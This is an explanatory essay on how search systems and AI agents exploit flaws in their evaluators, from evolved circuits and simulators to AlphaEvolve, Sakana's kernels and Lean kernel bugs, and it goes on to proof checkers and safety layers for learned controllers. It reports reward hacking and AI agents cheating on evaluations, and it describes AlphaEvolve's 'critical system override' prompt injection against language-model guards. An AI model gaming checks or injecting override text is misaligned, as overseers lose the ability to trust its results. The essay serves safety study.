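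Thompson then worked out which cells the circuit needed. He first traced every path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. Next, he held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each one fixed unless performance got worse. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no path to the output. Holding one of these constant severely degraded the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its output as an input. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

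The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%. Another circuit from the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance.

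Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would then score badly. Thompson acknowledged that this might not be enough, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

The circuit in this experiment could tell the tones apart, so the score was sound, but the usual description of the chip was wrong. Engineers treat a logic gate as a device that outputs 0 or 1, but it is a small group of transistors that can take any voltage in between and can disturb its neighbours. The search kept whatever worked on the physical chip, including effects that the usual description leaves out.

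### An oscillator that was a radio

A similar search did score well without producing the intended circuit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady frequency. The circuit was supposed to oscillate at 25 kHz using ten transistors and no capacitors. The search controlled a board of programmable switches that could connect the transistors in any combination.

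Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search no basis for choosing among them. Layzell added a reward for a strong output signal, even if the signal was noise. With this added reward, 10 of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

Some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The score depended on only 2 milliseconds of output, and the signals were steady enough over that time to score well. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input impedance that such a receiver needs. The output voltage of many of these circuits rose when someone brought a hand close.

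Other circuits in Layzell's experiments worked but relied on equipment that nobody had meant to include. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current could flow to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite extensive filtering of the mains supply.

In both sets of experiments, the actions available to the search were fixed. Thompson notes that no setting could damage the chip, so the search needed no safety checks. But the designers had limited only the settings, and the effects of a setting could extend to a neighbouring cell or to a computer across the room. Their model of the domain left out physics that the search could reach, so even a full list of the inputs to Layzell's board would have omitted the soldering iron.

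Bird and Layzell see this as an opportunity as well as a problem, since a search that can use anything around it may produce a new kind of sensor. They acknowledge that constraining the search would make the circuits easier to understand but would prevent such inventions.

### Searching in simulation instead

The obvious reply is to run the search in simulation instead of on real hardware. A simulated circuit can't pick up radio waves if the simulator contains none. Bird and Layzell argue that a programmer has to specify in advance everything that can interact in a simulation. They consider it practically impossible for a simulated search to discover a truly new sensor, which is an advantage for containment.

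However, a simulator is only a model of the domain, and a search can exploit its mistakes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who saw this happen. In one, Robert Feldt was evolving a controller for the brakes that stop a landing aircraft with a cable. The score penalised large forces on the aircraft. The search found controllers that applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero. As a result, controllers that would have destroyed a real aircraft got perfect scores.

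In another account, simulated creatures evolved to move across the ground. The simulator calculated their positions in small time steps, so a creature could sink slightly into the floor before the program detected the overlap. The program then pushed the creature out, and the creatures evolved to use these pushes as free energy.

Researchers told these anecdotes because they thought them worth telling, so the anecdotes are not evidence of how often such faults occur, but they do show that simulation replaces one gap in the model with another. This is usually an improvement, because a simulated crash hurts nobody and a programmer who finds an overflow can fix it, whereas nobody can remove electromagnetic coupling from silicon. But simulation protects people only while the design stays in the simulator, and people eventually use any useful design outside it.

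Simulators can also miss solutions that would work. Bird and Layzell describe a simulation of the evolved oscillators that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits. The simulated circuits did not oscillate.

The test can be wrong even when the thing being designed is a program, which the computer can run without a simulator. Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolutionary search. Given a broken sorting program and tests that checked only whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another case, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file and output nothing.

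### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs a similar search with a language model in place of random mutation. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe its loop:

1. Start with a few simple programs that attempt the problem.
2. Give some of the better-scoring programs to a language model, with any advice from the user, and ask for modified versions.
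3. Run each new program through the evaluator, which here is a fixed piece of code.
4. Keep the higher-scoring programs as the basis for the next round.

Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search for a solution, instead of programs that state one. The evaluator gives each program a time budget, say 100 seconds, and scores the best mathematical object it finds. The next program can start from the best object so far. A call to the language model is slow and takes a lot of compute, but it can produce a program that searches millions of candidates with little compute.

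They tried the system on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, when the previous record was 592. It also placed 112 points on a 64 by 64 grid so that no three formed an isosceles triangle, which an earlier team had failed to do in months of trying.

They also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited a flaw in the evaluator. Often the evaluator checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. If an evaluator checks that a function is positive at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a function that dips below zero at 0.05 will pass. On the first problem they attempted, the score depended on an integral that the evaluator approximated numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a wildly irregular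 function for which the approximation was badly wrong, which produced an impossibly high score.

#### A worked example

One of their test problems concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of the pairs. A graph's edge density is the fraction of pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the fraction of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already solved it, so the team could compare AlphaEvolve's answer with his exact solution.

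AlphaEvolve had to return 100 objects representing very large graphs. Each was plotted as a point, with edge density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical. The first evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than that of the exact solution.

The exact curve has corners and bulges upwards between them, so a straight line from one corner to the next passes below the curve, through combinations of densities that no graph can have. One corner is at edge density 1/2, where the minimum triangle density is 0, and the next is at 2/3, where the minimum is 2/9, or about 0.222. Halfway between them, at 7/12, the straight line is at 0.111, while Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines between them cut off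 as much of the bulges as possible.

The team repaired the evaluator with two facts that they could prove. Removing edges never adds triangles, and adding edges raises the triangle density by at most three times the rise in edge density. So if a graph has edge density ρ₀ and triangle density t₀, the lowest possible triangle density at another edge density ρ is

- at most t₀, if ρ is smaller than ρ₀;
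- at most t₀ + 3(ρ − ρ₀), if ρ is larger.

At 7/12, the graph at 2/3 gives an upper limit of 0.222, and the graph at 1/2 gives 0 + 3 × 1/12 = 0.25. The new evaluator uses the lower of the two, 0.222, which is well above the true minimum. AlphaEvolve can lower this limit only by supplying a real graph with few triangles and an edge density near 7/12. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

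The repaired score is still inaccurate, but it can only underrate a set of graphs, so a search cannot exploit its errors to get a higher score.

AlphaEvolve found the flaw without needing to understand the problem. To make the task harder, the team had not told it what the numbers meant and had asked only for 100 lists that improved the score. The flaw was easy to notice because the score beat a proven optimum. An unsolved problem would have no proven optimum to reveal an exploit that produced a modest, believable improvement.

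#### Other repairs

Georgiev and colleagues used or suggested different measures for different weak points:

| Task | Weak point | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a function that does well on an integral | The numerical approximation fails for irregular functions | Allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed size |
| Find where a function last changes sign | Fast arithmetic introduces rounding errors | Use exact fractions, which are slower |
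| Arrange infinite cylinders so that each touches all the others | Nearly parallel cylinders could exploit rounding errors | Require every contact to lie inside a cube of fixed size |
| Identify a hidden function by asking a language model about it | The model sometimes gave the function away | Accept only "yes" or "no", and treat any other reply as "yes" |

The hidden-function task was one of two experiments in which the evaluator relied on cheap language models. In the other, a logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve had to question three guards, some of whom might lie, and then open the door with the largest prize. Language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve quickly found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models made mistakes on the complicated questions.

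Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then used prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model disregard its instructions. Its final version included a "critical system override" that told the guard to answer truthfully, and it won $110 every time. The strategy was already correct, so the injection made up for a faulty evaluator, but the same trick would work just as well for a program with a wrong answer.

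In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026), a later user, describes closing loopholes. One task was to reconstruct a graph from a set of "cards", each showing the graph with one point missing. Early evaluators compared cards by computing a short code for each. Two different graphs can share a code, so a program might match the codes without reconstructing the graph. Bérczi replaced the codes with exact comparisons. The evaluator also shuffled the labels on every card, because consistent labels would have revealed how the cards fitted together. It tested each graph under five different shufflings and counted only the worst result.

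Under the stricter rules, AlphaEvolve found a program that reconstructed all 896 planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without any edges crossing) in the test set. This is good evidence that the program does the intended task on graphs like those, though it doesn't prove that the program works on all of them.

Bérczi ran about ten experiments on each problem and found several short runs more useful than a single long one, because each run revealed loopholes to close before the next. The person closing the loopholes becomes part of the evaluator. This works as long as that person can recognise exploits and bad results do no harm before they are caught.

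Mathematics suits this approach because the output is an object that people can examine after the search. For some problems, Georgiev and colleagues used a fast, rough evaluator during the search and a stricter one on the final result. In one case they also obtained a formal proof, which a computer can check step by step.

### Sakana's faster kernels

A company may publish a result that came from a flaw in its evaluator. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced *The AI CUDA Engineer*, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. The evaluator checked that each new kernel gave the same answer as a standard one, then timed it. Sakana reported that its kernels were typically 10 to 100 times faster than standard code.

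Within days, outside users tested the published kernels and found that one Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster was actually three times slower. It seemed to pass the correctness check by reusing the standard kernel's answer, which was still in memory from the previous step, so it could finish quickly while doing almost none of the calculation. When it ran before the standard kernel, there was no answer to reuse and it failed the check.

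TechCrunch (2025) reported in *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* that Sakana had acknowledged that the system found ways around the correctness checks, and had apologised. The company said it had made the evaluator more robust and would revise its results.

The kernel ran in the same process as the standard kernel, as the evaluator intended, and shared its memory, so it needed no unusual access to reach the leftover answer. Like the radio signals in Layzell's laboratory, that answer was part of the test environment that nobody had thought of as an input. A 150-fold speed-up should have aroused suspicion, but people looking for a breakthrough have a reason to believe a surprising score.

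### General agents in 2026

Evolutionary search finds flaws by trying many candidates. A general agent can also read the test code, reason about how it works, and change the files if it has access to them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) reports more than 100 AI-model solutions that its compilers judged to be cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

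In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models exploit their scores in more sophisticated ways and may cheat more severely when easier routes are blocked. If so, closing the obvious loopholes could leave developers with rarer exploits that are harder to spot.

Even rare exploits add up when agents run many tasks. For example, a model that cheated in 1% of its runs would do so in about 100 of every 10,000.

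Test environments can also be less isolated than their designers believe. If a configuration mistake connected a security test to the internet, a model that had been told it was in a simulation could break into a real company's computers while doing exactly the task it was given.

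## Proof search: accepting only what a checker can verify

AlphaEvolve and GenProg exploited gaps in their evaluators, such as the untested values between two sample points. Mathematicians have an evaluator that is meant to have no such gaps, a program that checks every step of a proof against the basic rules of logic. A proof written in enough detail for a program to check is called a formal proof, and the software for writing and checking formal proofs is called a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013, and its library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

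A proof assistant makes it possible to separate finding a proof from checking it. A generator can search by any method and with any amount of computing, and a checker then accepts or rejects the finished proof. In Lean, the checker is the kernel, a small program that must approve every proof. Nobody needs to trust the rest of the software, or the person or AI that wrote the proof. As long as the kernel has no mistakes, a stronger generator can prove more theorems but can't get a false one accepted.

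### Checking a small theorem

Take the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Here is a proof:

1. x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1).
2. (x − 1)² is never negative, because it is a square.
3. x + 1 is not negative, because x is at least −1.
4. The product of two numbers that are not negative is not negative.

The hard part is thinking of line 1, which is easy to check by multiplying out the right-hand side and comparing the coefficients. Each of the other lines applies a standard fact, and the checker only has to confirm that the fact applies. The proof covers every x from −1 upwards, which no test on sample values could do.

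The gap between finding a proof and checking it widens as proofs get longer. If a generator has ten plausible options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, but the checker reads only one. Checking even a huge proof is quick compared with that search. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independent checker took about 28 minutes to go through the 17-million-line proof in November 2026.

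Now suppose that the generator wants to deceive people, and writes in line 1 that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². Multiplying this out gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial, so the kernel rejects the proof. It would also reject the proof if an honest student had made the same mistake, because it checks only the proof and not the motives of whoever wrote it.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how writing a proof in Lean exposed a gap in it. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had settled a famous problem about magic squares made of square numbers. A journal's reviewer thought this very unlikely and advised him to write the proof in Lean. When he did, with AI agents doing most of the typing, he had to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over. He had shown that a certain polynomial was not the square of another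 polynomial, but he needed to show that its values were never squares. The second claim does not follow from the first. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

A proof could still assume what it is supposed to prove. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and most of mathematics needs only three standard ones, so an extra assumption would appear in the list. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be designed to trick the software. It classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends stricter checks for them.

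### The Collatz "disproof"

The argument so far assumes that the kernel has no mistakes, but Lean's developers had long advised against relying on a single program. Anyone can write another kernel for Lean, and disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone, according to June slides from Lean (2026). The main independent kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

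On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug could make the kernel accept any statement, even a false one. But according to the release notes (Lean, 2026), an attacker who could exploit it already had simpler ways to cheat, and it did not affect the recommended method for checking suspicious proofs.

The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel accepted the supposed proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

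*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the bogus proof passed both programs. Lean's kernel failed to examine one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda examined that part, but its old version skipped a check on a certain kind of expression. The false step was in the part that Lean's kernel ignored, in a form that the old nanoda allowed.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so this showed how serious the bug was. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. They acknowledge in their release notes (Lean, 2026) that the bug worked even against the recommended checking method. Nanoda's developers had fixed their own bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the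 disproof.

Kumar thinks this timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work as long as people keep both programs up to date, because the disproof needed two separate bugs.

A second checker helps catch accidental errors. If two checkers each miss one flawed proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. But these odds don't apply to a generator that can test its attempts against both checkers, since it needs to find only one flawed proof that both accept. KataGo's errors on ring-shaped groups were similarly rare in ordinary play and easy to exploit once somebody had searched for them.

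Some people suggested restricting the programming features that had let the disproof reach the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could bypass those features by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject a bad proof without relying on any other part of the system to block it.

### Criticism and the wider bug hunt

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blamed Lean's design, arguing that its kernel contains too much. Lean builds in rules for complicated kinds of definition, whereas other systems start from a few simple principles and derive the rest outside the kernel. Deriving these rules is tedious, but a mistake in the derivation can't produce a false theorem. He also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel.

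Two days later, some evidence emerged against the second point. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reported that nanoda caught every one the AI found. Because these bugs came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often an independent checker would save a mathematician from an ordinary error. Paulson's first point still stands, and Lean's developers have since begun to simplify the kernel.

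De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August about the wider search for kernel bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026), he described AI agents as very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's software, including the kernel.

Some of the software outside the kernel also has to work. In September, Ilunga (2026) showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean could display its usual marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The kernel's rules were sound, but Lean had a bug in how it handled text. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

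By then there were several known ways for a hostile generator to fool Lean, all of which the developers fixed. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to fool it without being asked, apart from publicity stunts arranged to look that way. This is mildly reassuring, but agents do exploit weaker tests unprompted, and kernel bugs may have been harder to find than a real proof.

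### Kernels with a proof of their own

Fixing bugs as people find them gives no assurance that none are left. Joachim Breitner, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, wanted a checker with a proof that it could never accept a false theorem. Under his close supervision, Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche, a new kernel in Lean, and its proof. On 15 October de Moura announced that Lean now came with four additional kernels, including con-leche and nanoda, and a command that runs them all on the same proof.

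The theorem about con-leche is that every collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation under which everything in the collection is true. No interpretation can make a contradiction true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. That rules out the kind of mistake behind the Collatz disproof. The proof doesn't slow down con-leche, which checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

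This still assumes that set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. It also assumes that the official kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche, although that kernel had contained several bugs a few months earlier. Con-leche would be unsafe only if it contained a mistake and the official kernel had accepted a false proof that the mistake wasn't there.

The last assumption is that the compiler correctly turned con-leche's source code into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. To go unnoticed, a compiler error would now have to affect two unrelated compilers in the same way.

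The new kernels were soon used to check a major proof. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He published only a four-page note and the Lean code. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the results used only the three standard axioms, and checked the whole proof with both nanoda and con-leche. The independent checks mattered because he had compiled the files with Lean 4.33.1, which still contained the bug Ilunga had found.

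### Proving the wrong statement

A perfect kernel would guarantee that a statement has a proof, but the statement might not say what people think it says. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless author might write this in Lean:

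∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier are more dangerous. Suppose the author required a, b and c to be positive but accidentally also required c to be smaller than a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, so it can't equal aⁿ + bⁿ, and the theorem is trivial. A generator would prove it immediately, and the kernel would rightly accept the proof. The statement is a proxy for what the author meant, and a proof search that has no other information will prove the easy version.

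In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, some with Lean code. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper could wrongly assume that it does.

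Even a short statement can depend on a lot of code. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to a known list. Groups are algebraic structures that can describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The list includes complicated exceptions called the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet define. To know what Axiom proved, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

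The project considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. That makes sense for errors such as a wrongly defined sporadic group, because the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't protect against a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally described every group, the classification would be true and easy to prove. Axiom's system proved the theorem as written in the code, and how closely that matches the textbook theorem depends on the definitions.

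The Riemann Hypothesis was in a better position, because experts had written its Lean statement years earlier and put it in Mathlib. Writing it had not been trivial. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals 0. Zeta has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input, so Lean gives it an arbitrary one there. Fukui recounts that an early version of the statement included this point. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false whether or not the real one is true. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point anyway.

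The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds:

1. Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several kernels had accepted the proof.

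A machine can do only the last three. People can cross-check the first, as Sutherland did by linking the result to two simpler statements that experts know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Neither statement mentions the zeros of the zeta function, so this check would probably have exposed an error in Lean's definition of the function.

### Can a machine check the translation?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no program can verify in every case that a formal statement matches the original English. Such a program would save people from having to read thousands of lines of definitions.

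Their argument uses equations such as x + y = n, where x and y must be natural numbers. A textbook might pick an equation of this type and define N as the smallest n for which it has no solution. It might then define r = 1/(N + 1) and state that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if N exists. For x + y = n, N does not exist, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution.

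They argue that a faithful translator should refuse to translate this passage. But an obvious translation uses Lean's function for the smallest member of a set, which returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. The translated theorem is true, but the textbook failed to define the number it is about.

To refuse in exactly the right cases, the translator would have to work out whether N exists for any equation the book might use. No program can do that. Mathematicians already knew that no program can tell, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether *some* n leaves an equation without solutions is harder. Even a program with access to the answers to the halting problem, the best-known problem that no computer can solve, couldn't do it in general.

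The proof is correct but matters less than it first seems. People can't decide these cases either, so the proof gives no reason to prefer a human translator. A translator could also write "if N exists, then …", which makes the textbook's hidden assumption explicit without having to decide whether it is true. The result also concerns a program that must handle every possible text, whereas mathematicians usually know whether the objects in their theorems exist.

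Even defining a faithful translation is difficult. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) starts from the range of formal versions that competent mathematicians would accept. It calls a translation F faithful, up to an error rate ε, if

Pr[F is provably equivalent to I] ≥ 1 − ε,

where I is drawn at random from the acceptable versions. Taken literally, this is too generous for theorems. Any two statements that have proofs are provably equivalent, since each holds whether or not you assume the other. "There are infinitely many prime numbers" would therefore count as a faithful translation of "there are infinitely many odd numbers". *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) compares the texts piece by piece instead. It links each part of the original to the matching part of the code, and a single unfaithful link makes the whole translation unfaithful. This would catch the change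 from "odd" to "prime", but somebody still has to judge each link.

In 2026, programs were not very good at judging whether a formal translation was faithful to the original mathematics. Meta announced that spring that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, mostly using other AI systems to check the translations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta had claimed success on 56% of the target statements in one book, but one of these users could not find a single one without a fatal error.

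The same paper also shows that a model whose only test is whether its code compiles may not formalise the argument it was given. In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write in Lean an argument for the polynomial theorem from earlier, but with the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². It returned a valid proof with the *right* factorisation, so anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been wrong. The paper reports a similar mismatch in OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in OpenAI's paper needs bounds on four extra derivatives, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five. The critique accepts that the Lean theorem is correct, but the Lean proof doesn't verify every argument in OpenAI's paper.

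This is a smaller problem for containment than for translating whole books. A generator can reach a theorem by any route, so nobody has to compare the intermediate steps with a written argument. People need to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. They can do that before the search begins, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis, so that having a proof in hand doesn't sway them towards accepting a convenient version of the statement.

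### Would a proof-only system be useful enough?

*Relevant limited AI*, an article from the former online encyclopedia Arbital, raises a different objection. It describes a hypothetical, strictly confined AI that can output only formal proofs. A simple checker in a sealed environment reads each proof, reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and then deletes it. People see only that digit.

Arbital says this "Provability Oracle" might be safe, because its designers would know every kind of option available to it. If the checker is secure, people can also trust what they learn about which theorems have proofs. But nobody had described a plan for using that knowledge to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. Proposing that people build only Provability Oracles wouldn't help either, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely, and an oracle wouldn't stop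 somebody from building another kind.

Proof search produced clearly useful results in 2026. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. Hales, who first proved that conjecture, notes that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines. Line count is a poor measure of difficulty, but the newer proof took far less human labour.

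Some of the results were about software. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe a system that proves the correctness of cryptographic code already in use. Conventional tools convert the code into Lean, existing libraries specify what it should do, and AI provers supply the proofs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and prove things about them. By November the agents had covered 4,071 functions and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

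An oracle limited to one digit could have told mathematicians that the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, which is what many of them most wanted to know. It could also have done most of the AI's part in the cryptography project, where people and conventional software supply the statements. The CPython project needed much more, because a proof about an inaccurate copy of the code would not establish anything about Python. The agents had to read the original code, write a Lean copy of each function and test it against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. Proofs about physical equipment also depend on an accurate model of the equipment.

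An oracle that deletes the proof also destroys ideas that mathematicians want to use on other problems. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around his own proof, and within days other mathematicians had proposed a joint project to produce a version that people could read. Letting people read the proof gives the AI a second way to influence them, though this influence is limited because every line must pass the kernel.

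The systems that produced these results were also very different from Arbital's oracle, because they were general agents such as Claude, which can write software and use a computer. The kernel limited which theorems people accepted from these systems, but not what else the systems did. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena Project, to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox, because code from an AI could in theory delete his files.

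So Arbital underestimated how useful checked proofs would be, or at least said little about it. Checked proofs can strengthen the checker itself, as con-leche shows, and secure software would help to contain other kinds of AI. Arbital's point about coordination has held up better. Companies could have built systems confined to proofs, but they built general systems and asked them for proofs.

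## Cooling plants and aircraft: safety layers around a learned controller

A proof checker can safely take half an hour over a proof, but a program that runs a cooling plant has to act every few minutes, and its actions change temperatures and pressures in real equipment. No kernel can approve these actions with certainty, because their effects depend on the weather, the condition of the pumps and how many people are in the building. Engineers instead put safety layers around the controller, which are simpler mechanisms that reject some of its actions and hand the plant to something more predictable when problems arise.

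### Google's data-centre controller

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, and human operators applied them. The operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment, but found that applying them by hand took too much effort. They asked whether they could get similar energy savings without the manual work. Critics of Karnofsky's tool AI proposal had predicted this kind of pressure to remove the human.

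Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the system that followed, which controls the cooling directly:

1. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to software in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
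3. The software discards actions it has low confidence in, and actions that would break safety constraints set by the operators.
4. It picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre.
5. The data centre's own control system checks the action against a separate set of constraints, then carries it out.

A bad action reaches the equipment only if it passes both sets of constraints. If the AI violates a constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state without sudden changes. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, which returns the plant to conventional rules.

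Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. These figures compare the plants with their own past performance, so other changes over the same period may account for part of the gain. Google had restricted the controller to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Even within that range, the controller surprised the operators by using winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

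### Trials in commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a similar controller in much more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it at two sites with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. One was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller used 50 sensor readings to choose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run.

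It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. Software can guarantee a limit on an action, because it can inspect the action before sending it. A limit on a future sensor reading depends on a prediction. The controller made each prediction with ten neural networks, which had the same design but started from different random weights, and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. If μ is their average prediction, σ the standard deviation and u the upper limit, an action survived only if

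μ + σ ≤ u.

Suppose the upper limit on a water temperature is 45°F (about 7°C), and the networks predict 44.5°F for a particular action. If σ is 0.3°F, the prediction plus σ is 44.8°F and the controller keeps the action. If σ is 0.8°F, the sum is 45.3°F and the controller discards the action.
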